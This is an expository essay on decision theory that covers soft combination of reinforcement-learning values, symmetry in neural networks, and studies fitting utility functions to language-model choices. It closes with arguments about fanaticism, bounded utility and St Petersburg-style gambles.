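The maximum is the right rule for "or" only if the agent chooses between the options. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, "A or B" is worth 10 to an agent who can choose, but 7 if a fair coin flip determines the outcome. This is also Jeffrey's average for two equally probable propositions. Raising B from 4 to 8 makes no difference to an agent who can choose A, but it raises the average to 9.

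There are also cases in between. Suppose the agent can load the coin, but it costs her more the further she moves it from fair. If the price is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old, "A or B" is worth

τ log(½ exp(10/τ) + ½ exp(4/τ)).

When τ is 5, she raises the chance of A to 77%. This gives her 8.61 on average, or 7.85 after a penalty of 0.76 for influencing the odds. When τ is 1, the same influence carries a smaller penalty, and "A or B" is worth 9.31. The formula approaches 10 as τ falls to zero and 7 as τ grows without limit. It is the certainty equivalent K_a with a = 1/τ, although here the agent has a little control over the odds instead of enjoying risk.

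### Adding exponentials

In the 2000s, Emanuel Todorov studied control problems in which an agent pays this kind of price at every step. By default it moves at random, and it can pay to change the probabilities. Its best value V then satisfies

exp(V(s)/τ) = exp(r(s)/τ) × Σ p(s′ given s) exp(V(s′)/τ),

where r(s) is the reward in state s, p gives the default probabilities, and the sum covers every next state s′. This equation is linear in the exponentials, which makes it easy to combine solutions. Suppose some tasks share the same r and p and differ only in their final rewards. If the exponentials of a new task's final rewards are a weighted sum of those in two old tasks, the same weights give its value everywhere:

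exp(V_new/τ) = w₁ exp(V₁/τ) + w₂ exp(V₂/τ).

For example, suppose τ is 1 and an agent leaves a room by the left or right exit, with equal probability by default. In the first task, the exponentials of the final rewards are 8 on the left and 2 on the right, so the exponential of the room's value is their average, 5. In the second task, they are 2 and 4, which gives 3. A task that mixes the two equally has final exponentials of 5 on the left and 3 on the right, so the exponential of the room's value is 4. This is also the average of the room's exponentials in the first two tasks. The room's value is then log 4, or about 1.39. Averaging the room's two old values directly would give about 1.35, which is too low.

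The rule is exact for this class of problems and works as a soft version of "or". Nangue Tasse and colleagues credit a 2019 paper by Benjamin van Niekerk and others with extending the rule to reinforcement learning with a bonus for unpredictable actions. They also credit it with showing that agents can solve "or" exactly in ordinary reinforcement learning.

"And" is harder. One approach is to average the values of the two tasks, but this can go wrong when they call for different choices later. Suppose a mother is planning an outing with Ann and Ben. One road leads to a junction where she must choose between a cinema, worth 10 to Ann and nothing to Ben, and a pool, worth 10 to Ben and nothing to Ann. Another road leads to a park worth 7 to each. The first road is worth 10 in a plan made for Ann alone and 10 in a plan made for Ben alone, so averaging gives it 10 and ranks it above the park.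 But the mother can visit only one of the two places, so the first road is really worth an average of 5, and the park is the better choice.

*Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) derives a limit on this kind of error. The limit suggests that more random policies are easier to combine, since two nearly random policies can't differ much in what they do later. In simulation, the method combined policies for a robot arm to reach new locations and did substantially better than an earlier algorithm. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) adds a correction for these later differences, which makes the value of the averaged task exact.

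Nangue Tasse and colleagues object that even an exact average is not quite the same as "and". If a robot receives the average of its rewards for "top" and "left", it gets about half the full reward for reaching a room that is at the top but not on the left, and may settle for such a room if one is nearby.

### Networks that respect symmetry

Neural networks can represent a very wide range of functions, so a network that learns the value of a basket may give a different answer if we list the fruit in a different order. The Deep Sets design, which Manzil Zaheer and colleagues introduced in 2017, prevents this. It gives the value of a collection as

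u(x₁, …, xₙ) = ρ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)),

where one network φ turns each item into a list of numbers, and another network ρ turns the total into a value. The order of the items can't matter, because it doesn't affect the total.

An additive scale is the special case in which φ gives a single number and ρ leaves it unchanged. With longer lists, the parts can interact, as they do for the woman who values a single shoe at 1, a pair at 20 and two left shoes at 2. If φ is (1, 0) for a left shoe and (0, 1) for a right one, the total (l, r) counts the shoes of each kind, and

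ρ(l, r) = l + r + 18 × min(l, r)

gives all the right values. In general, the form can represent any value that doesn't depend on order, as long as the lists are long enough to distinguish collections with different values. It is therefore a weak assumption about preferences, but it spares the network from learning each order separately.

Symmetry can also relate situations to each other. Suppose a transformation g, such as a mirror, acts on both states and actions and leaves rewards and transition probabilities unchanged. Then

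Q(g(s), g(a)) = Q(s, a).

*MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) builds this equation into a network by making symmetric pairs of states and actions share weights. The network then has fewer weights to learn, and it learned faster in the paper's experiments. The engineer has to specify the symmetries, and the method then constructs the layers automatically.

Two rooms are far apart under bisimulation distance if the same prize of 10 is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. A network with mirror symmetry built in swaps the doors along with the rooms, so it treats opening the left door in one room and the right door in the other as the same choice.

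However, the network can't learn about an asymmetry that the engineer overlooked. Suppose the right-hand door sticks, so that the prize behind it is worth only 8 after the effort of opening the door, while the left-hand prize is worth 10. The network must still give both choices the same value. If it minimises squared error and sees both rooms equally often, that value will be the average, 9, however much experience it has.

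### Utilities measured in language models

Engineers don't usually build a utility function into a language model, but we can ask whether its choices fit one. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 outcomes in words, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. They then treated the utility of each outcome x as normally distributed, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that

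P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and chose the means and variances that best fitted the answers.

The fit improved with model size. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Larger models' utility for a lottery was also closer to its expected utility, the average utility of its prizes. In 20 two-step scenarios, larger models' utilities for starting points more closely matched the values implied by the rewards at the end points. Linear probes, which predict utility as a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, also became more accurate with size.

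To study quantities, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be lives in a certain country. They fitted the curve

u(N) = a·ln(N) + b

for each good and report that it often fits very well. Each doubling then adds the same utility, about 0.69a, so going from 1 unit to 2 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The curves also imply rates of exchange. If two goods have a = 1 and their values of b differ by 2.3, one unit of the better good is worth ten of the other, because ln 10 is 2.3. By this method, the model GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States.

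The logarithmic curve doesn't show how the value of a mixed bundle depends on its parts, because each outcome contained only one kind of good. It also may not hold for gambles, since the spacing of the utilities comes from how consistently a model chooses, not from which gambles it accepts. If it does hold, a model's choices between gambles should stay the same when we double every prize, but may change when we add the same amount to each.

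Another of their results conflicts with using a reward and a constant discount. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the discount for each further month gets smaller as the delay grows. An agent that applies such a curve at every date can reverse its preference between two sums when both are delayed by the same extra time, which violates memorylessness.

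### Objections to the measurements

If a model always picks the first option, averaging its answers over both orders of a question gives an even split, so the fitted utilities represent the model as indifferent and hide its position bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models are coherent about the economic content of investment portfolios but often weight identical portfolios differently when the label or position changes.

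Wording can matter even more. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem, 20 times each. The models chose the second option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other. A utility function over outcomes can't explain this difference, because the outcomes are the same, so the function would have to assign utilities to descriptions.

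A single utility function may also misdescribe the randomness in a model's choices. If each outcome's utility varies independently around its mean, as Mazeika and colleagues assume, the outcome with the higher mean wins more than half the time, so majority choices can't form a cycle. But suppose a model switches at random between three fixed rankings: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, so its majority choices do form a cycle.

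*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports evidence for mixtures of this kind. Seven open-weight models compared the populations of cities, the half-lives of atoms, jokes, and moral dilemmas about a runaway car. No single noisy utility could explain the models' intransitive choices, even after the analysis controlled for wording, order and labels. A mixture of several rankings predicted new choices better.

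Finally, a model's choices between outcomes may not influence what it does. Mazeika and colleagues found that when the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but these answers are still only stated preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four domains. The utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices, but the models did not produce better work when a preferred outcome was at stake. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes such a test. The prompt for a task, such as writing an essay, includes an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking, and a panel of three language models judges which output is better. No model did reliably better work for the outcomes it preferred on any of the four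 tasks.

So the fitted utilities can predict answers to one kind of question without predicting behaviour in general. This limits what we can conclude from the exchange rates between lives, which come from that kind of question.

### Do a model's values add up?

Economists use the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference to check whether choices between bundles fit any utility function. Suppose a model buys one apple and two pears when apples cost $1 and pears $2, but two apples and one pear when the prices are swapped. Each time it spends $5 when it could have had the other bundle for $4, so each bundle seems better than the other. The axiom rules out such contradictions, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using it to test and train language models. But passing this test wouldn't show that a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values, since someone who wants shoes only in pairs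 would also pass.

When choices involve money, one question is whether an item's value and its price simply add up. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines models that judge flights, apartments and hotel rooms on behalf of a person who has described what they want. It assumes that an item x at price p is worth U(x) − p, where U(x) can be any number of dollars. If a model judges one hotel room to be worth $30 more than another, it should be indifferent between the better room at $130 and the other at $100. The paper reports that the models' answers to different kinds of question are not consistent with this formula. Interactions between a room's features can't explain the inconsistency, because U doesn't have to be additive in those features. Either the models misjudge some values, or the people they judge for don't value money and rooms separately.

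The most direct test of addition concerns moral judgments. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models which of two people was morally better. They first described each person by a single act, drawn from a list of 229, and then by two acts, in 160 combinations. From 29,134 choices they calculated Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Like the logit rule, Elo ratings measure value by the odds of a choice.

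The sum of the ratings for two acts explained 73% of the variation in the ratings for people who had done both. But each extra point in the sum raised the combined rating by only 0.86 points on average. The procedure causes a little of this shortfall, since the increase was 0.97 points for a simulated judge who added perfectly.

All ten models also rated a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong higher than a person with two minor virtues, by 35 points on average. The sums were almost equal, and compression doesn't explain the gap. A lead of 35 points is modest, since it means winning about 55% of the time. On five comparisons of this kind, 25 human participants were divided, while all ten models favoured the same person.

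Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rule is not additive. The models do not add the ratings that the acts receive alone, but they might still be adding values on another scale. Suppose an extreme virtue counts as 3, a minor virtue as 1, a minor wrong as −0.9 and an extreme wrong as −3. An extreme virtue and a minor wrong then total 2.1, more than the 2 for two minor virtues. Two minor wrongs total −1.8, more than the −2 for an extreme wrong and a minor virtue. Both orderings match the models' judgments. To rule out every additive scale, we would have to find a failure of separability, such as two acts whose order changes when we add the same third act to each.

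An additive scale would also have a natural zero, which fitted utilities normally lack. *AI Wellbeing* (Ren et al., 2026) claims to find a zero point that separates experiences that are good for a model from those that are bad for it. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), this zero point lets Ren and colleagues give their utilities a sign and describe them as functional pleasure and pain, while remaining agnostic about whether the models are conscious. If the values of experiences are additive, adding an experience rated at zero to a conversation should make the whole neither better nor worse, which provides a simple check on any proposed zero.

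## Can value add up without limit and still fit expected utility?

On an additive scale, each additional copy of something good adds as much value as the first. Many utilitarians value happy lives this way. If each life is worth 1, then n lives are worth n, and the value of a population has no upper limit. Suppose a utilitarian also uses the number of lives as her VNM utility, so she ranks lotteries by the expected number of lives.

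The VNM theorem allows this, because it covers lotteries with finitely many prizes and any numbers can be the utilities of those prizes.

Her preferences are still hard to accept, because she would give up a million lives for certain in exchange for a one in a trillion chance of slightly more than 10¹⁸ lives. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any probability above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that V with that probability, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call nearly the same claim recklessness. They show that recklessness holds for an expected utility maximiser exactly when her utility has no upper limit.

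### Infinitely many prizes

Suppose we toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and create 2ᵏ lives if this takes k tosses. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced the problem in 1713, according to the encyclopedia entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, which describes the game with prizes in dollars. The first heads comes on toss k with probability 1/2ᵏ, so each possible k adds 1/2ᵏ × 2ᵏ = 1 to the expected number of lives, and the total is infinite. No VNM utility can be infinite, so if we count this gamble as a lottery, the utilitarian must violate an axiom.

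We can find out which by comparing the gamble with a shortened version that stops after n tosses and yields nothing if they all land tails. The shortened version has finitely many prizes and an expected value of n, so she finds it as good as n lives for certain. The full gamble never yields fewer lives and sometimes yields more, so it must be better. This is true for every n, so the full gamble is better than any number of lives for certain.

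Suppose a ticket lets her play the full gamble with probability p and otherwise gives her nothing. It is better than a ticket for the shortened version with the same probability, which is worth pn. For any p above 0, we can choose n so that pn is more than 1, which makes the full-gamble ticket better than one life for certain. If p is one in a million, for example, an n of two million makes pn equal 2. But if p is 0, she gets nothing, which is worse than one life. So no p makes the ticket exactly as good as one life. This violates continuity, because she ranks one life between nothing and the full gamble. Beckstead and Thomas trace the point back at least to Kenneth Arrow in 1965. With this gamble included, the VNM continuity axiom rules out unlimited utility even without Grandmont's stronger condition.

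The gamble is also better than each of its possible results, because they are all finite. Suppose she can choose between two independent gambles of this kind. Whatever number of lives the first yields, she would prefer the unplayed second gamble to that result. But before either is played, the second is no better than the first.

### Limiting utility

An upper limit on utility removes these problems, at least for gains. But then further lives must add less and less, because an endless series of equal gains would exceed any limit.

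Suppose utility is v/(v + 1), where v is the number of lives. One life for certain has a utility of 0.5, and a coin toss for three lives or none has an expected utility of 0.375, so the agent prefers the certain life. If three other lives exist elsewhere whatever she does, the certain option has a utility of 0.8 and the toss has an expected utility of about 0.804, so she prefers the toss. If v counts everyone who ever lives, her choice can therefore depend on how many people lived in ancient Egypt.

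Philosophers call this kind of complaint the Egyptology objection. Jeff McMahan raised it in 1981 against judging populations by their average welfare, because the value of having a child would then depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Wilkinson extends it to risk with a condition called Background Independence. Under this condition, if one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains so when we add the same certain outcome to every prize in both.

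This is invariance under shifts in v, so a VNM agent who satisfies it must have a utility function that is linear or exponential in v. When gains and losses can be of any size, neither kind of function is bounded both above and below. She must therefore be fanatical about gains, losses, or both. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) proves a similar result from weaker premises, which do not require her to rank every pair of lotteries or to satisfy continuity.

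### The exponential case

The utility 1 − 2^(−v) might look like a good compromise. It never exceeds 1, so no chance of a large gain can overwhelm everything else. Like every exponential utility, it also satisfies Background Independence. Even an uncertain background of b lives doesn't change how the options rank, if b is independent of the choice and the expected value of 2^(−b) is finite. The background then multiplies the expected value of 2^(−v) by the same factor for every option.

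However, this agent is extremely cautious about large gains. Ten lives for certain have a utility of 0.99902. A 99.9% chance of any larger number, and nothing otherwise, has an expected utility below 0.999, so she prefers the ten lives even if the larger number is 10¹⁰⁰.

Her utility also has no lower limit. If a negative v represents lives so bad that they make the world worse, a loss of k has a utility of 1 − 2ᵏ. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 20 is then worse than losing 1 for certain, since the expected utilities are about −1.05 and −1. If she instead loses k when a coin first lands heads on toss k, her average loss is only 2, but her expected utility is minus infinity, and continuity fails as before.

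Russell shows that the trouble comes from combining caution with Background Independence. If an agent prefers a certain 1 to an even chance of 0 or 2, then by Background Independence she must also prefer 0 to an even chance of −1 or 1, and −1 to an even chance of −2 or 0. So each further loss of 1 lowers her utility by more than the one before, and the total drop in utility has no limit.

### Arguments for fanaticism

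The conflict also arises outside expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then a hundred years with a probability of 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

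If every trade is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. Any theory must therefore be reckless and accept this conclusion, reject transitivity, or be timid, which means that some tiny drops in probability outweigh any finite increase in the prize. An agent whose utility for v years is 1 − 2^(−v) is very timid. She accepts the trade for ten years but refuses the next one for a hundred, because her utility for ten years is already so close to 1 that the extra 0.1% risk outweighs the gain from more years.

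Some people will find timidity easier to accept than recklessness, so Beckstead and Thomas argue against it without relying on the trades. Suppose we can create either N lives with probability p or n lives with a much smaller probability q, where N is much larger than n. The two chances depend on events that can't both happen. The first option is clearly better. Now suppose that n lives will exist in a distant galaxy if the first event happens, whatever we do. Counting those lives, the first option gives n + N lives with probability p, and the second gives n lives with probability p + q. If the galaxy is irrelevant to our choice, the first option is still better, so a big enough prize does make up for a slightly lower probability. As with the devil's offers, repeating this step leads to recklessness.

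An independent background doesn't affect the preferences of the agent with the exponential utility function, but this one does. Suppose p is 50%, q is 1% and n is 10. Ten lives will already exist if the first event happens, so creating more in that case can add at most 0.0005 to her expected utility. Creating ten lives if the second event happens adds almost 0.01. So, because of people she can't affect, she prefers a 1% chance of creating ten lives to a 50% chance of creating any number.

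In Russell's version, besides transitivity, the argument needs two premises:

- More is Better: a much higher chance of many more lives is better than a smaller chance of fewer.
- Separability: for all prospects X, Y and A, X is better than Y exactly when X together with A is better than Y together with A.

A prospect here is a lottery that also specifies which events lead to which prizes. Separability now applies to uncertain prospects, so it is much stronger than the condition for sure outcomes. A can depend on the same events as X and Y.

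Wilkinson argues for fanaticism using background value that is independent of our choice. Suppose fanaticism is false, so that for some value and some probability, say one life and 1%, no prize with that probability is better than the certain life. By Background Independence, this remains true whatever known value we add to both options. But suppose we are very uncertain how much value existed in the ancient Indus Valley. Adding one life for certain brings the world up to a given total only if it would otherwise fall exactly one life short. A 1% chance of an enormous prize does so in 1% of the cases where the world would fall short by any amount up to the size of the prize. If our uncertainty is spread widely enough in both directions, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching every total.

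We must then prefer the gamble, although we know that we would not prefer it after learning what happened in the Indus Valley, whatever the answer was. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. According to Russell, this argument needs Background Independence and two further premises, along with assumptions about how nearby and distant value can make up for each other:

- Stochastic Dominance: if X is at least as likely as Y to turn out at least as well as any given outcome, X is at least as good as Y, and if it is more likely for some outcome, X is better.
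- Negative Reflection: if X is not better than Y given any possible answer to some question, X is not better than Y.

### The premises conflict

Russell replies that both sets of premises lead to contradictions. Separability conflicts with Stochastic Dominance if only the total number of lives matters. To show this, we toss a coin until it lands heads, and toss a separate bonus coin. The table gives the number of lives if the first heads comes on toss 1, 2, 3 and so on.

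| Gamble | Bonus coin lands heads | Bonus coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8, … | 2, 4, 8, … |
| X | 1, 1, 1, … | 3, 7, 15, … |
| Y | 3, 7, 15, … | 1, 1, 1, … |
| X and Y together | 4, 8, 16, … | 4, 8, 16, … |

X yields 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8 and so on, and Y yields the same numbers with the same probabilities. W yields one more life than X or Y at each probability, so by Stochastic Dominance it is better than either. By Separability, having W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than having X here and W there, which is better than having X here and Y there. But two copies of W yield a total of 4, 8, 16 and so on, with the same probabilities as X and Y together, so the same result would be better than itself.

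Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane first proved a result of this kind in 2009. Their result doesn't involve utilities, so we can't avoid it by replacing real numbers with something else.

A different problem with Negative Reflection is that it and Stochastic Dominance can't both be premises of a sound argument for fanaticism. If fanaticism is true, we can construct two independent gambles, A and B, that are like the St Petersburg gamble, with slightly better prizes in A. By Stochastic Dominance, A is better than B. But whatever A yields is finite, and B, while still unplayed, is better than that result. Negative Reflection then implies that A is not better than B. So the two principles together imply that fanaticism is false.

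Beckstead and Thomas could limit Separability to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. This version is consistent with Stochastic Dominance and still supports their argument. But Russell suspects that any reason to believe the limited version is also a reason to believe the full one. For example, if distant lives are irrelevant because we can't affect them, they should be irrelevant however many outcomes are possible.

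*A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* (Goodsell 2020) uses the same kind of gamble to weaken the Egyptology objection. Suppose that in the distant past God tossed a coin until it landed tails, which took n tosses, and then pressed a red or a blue button at random. We can either arrange for 2ⁿ children to exist now if God pressed red, or arrange for them to exist now if God pressed blue. The choice doesn't seem to matter, since each child has the same chance of existing either way. But suppose the pharaoh Ramesses II had already arranged for 2ⁿ Egyptians to exist if God pressed blue.

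If we choose red, there will be 2ⁿ extra people whichever button God pressed, so the total is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. If we choose blue, the total is 0 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. So red is better by Stochastic Dominance. If Ramesses had chosen red, we should choose blue. Anyone who accepts Stochastic Dominance and prefers larger populations must therefore sometimes let what happened in ancient Egypt affect their choice, even if utility has no limit.

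### The ways out

The simplest response is to allow only lotteries with a finite expected number of lives. The utilitarian can then keep unlimited additive utility, all four axioms and Separability. But she remains a fanatic, and she has no general way to compare the lotteries she has excluded. Russell thinks we can't dismiss those lotteries as mere puzzles, because there are infinitely many live possibilities for what our universe is like, including very good and very bad ones.

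Bounding utility above and below preserves the VNM axioms for every lottery. One way is to make utility a bounded function of total value, but this introduces background dependence. Beckstead and Thomas add that maximizing such a function can mean taking bets that look as strange as the fanatic's. In their example, the people of a utopia are almost sure that history went well, in which case utility is already near its upper limit. They might then prefer a policy that helps a few people only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true over one that helps everyone if the theory is false.

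Alternatively, we can limit the utility of each region separately and add the results, as in a model that Russell describes. This satisfies Separability, but it makes total utility depend on where people live. If the utility of each galaxy is v/(v + 1), ten lives in one galaxy have a utility of 0.91, but five in each of two galaxies have a total of 1.67. A galaxy can also contain so much value that no further improvement there makes up for a large loss in another.

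Others would ignore tiny probabilities. If we ignore every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, the result depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years counts for nothing if we divide those years into enough slightly different versions. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by discounting the best and worst tails of a lottery, using them only to break ties. But if the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a chance just below it of 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of one life. A probability of 0.000011 is above the threshold, so a large enough prize with that probability still beats any certain good. Ignoring small probabilities also violates independence, so this is no longer expected utility theory.

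Wilkinson argues that any theory without fanaticism has one of two faults. Either it is this sensitive to tiny changes in probability, or multiplying every value in two lotteries by the same number can change which is better. A bounded utility function can have the second fault. For the agent with utility v/(v + 1), a certain 1 is better than an even chance of 3 or nothing, but a certain 0.1 is worse than an even chance of 0.3 or nothing.

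We could instead keep unlimited value, admit every gamble and give up Separability. This means giving up more than the irrelevance of distant galaxies. In another of Goodsell's examples, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, on toss n. Under one plan, Ann and Bob each receive a welfare of 2ⁿ. Under the other, a second coin decides which of them receives 2ⁿ⁺¹, and the other receives 2. Under both plans, each person has a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4 and so on, so Ann and Bob are both indifferent between the plans. But for any n, the total is 2 higher under the second plan. Someone who prefers the second plan for its higher total violates Harsanyi's condition that a group must be indifferent when all its members are.

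Giving up Separability doesn't restore continuity, so an agent who admits the St Petersburg gamble must also give up real-valued utility. She could assign the gamble an infinite value, but then any chance of playing it, however small, is better than any finite good. She would also have to give the same infinite value to a gamble that always yields one more life than the St Petersburg gamble does. Russell reports a proof by Luc Lauwers that, with unlimited utilities, no explicitly constructible ranking both covers every pair of prospects and satisfies an independence axiom.

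The agent could leave some prospects unranked. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that we can't satisfy the intuition against fanaticism in full generality, because it conflicts with a minimal dominance principle, a ban on cyclic preferences, and the claim that any outcome could be better or worse. The paper suggests incomplete preferences for people who still find fanaticism counterintuitive, but these give the agent less guidance. On a version that Russell discusses, an extreme long shot is neither better nor worse than a safe option, so she may choose either.

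She may be vulnerable to fanaticism even if she is unsure which of these answers is right. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who gives some credence to several theories of value, each with its own VNM utility. If her own preferences meet the VNM axioms and respect any verdict shared by all the theories, Harsanyi's theorem implies that her utility is a weighted sum of theirs. If any utility with a positive weight has no upper limit, neither does the sum. Suppose the number of lives, v, has a weight of 0.001 and the bounded utility v/(v + 1) has a weight of 0.999. A certainty of one life has a utility of about 0.5, while a one in a million chance of 10¹⁰ lives has an expected utility of about 10, so she prefers the gamble. She could avoid this by following only the theory she thinks most likely, but then she would sometimes have no preference between two options when every other theory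 she takes seriously ranks the same one higher.
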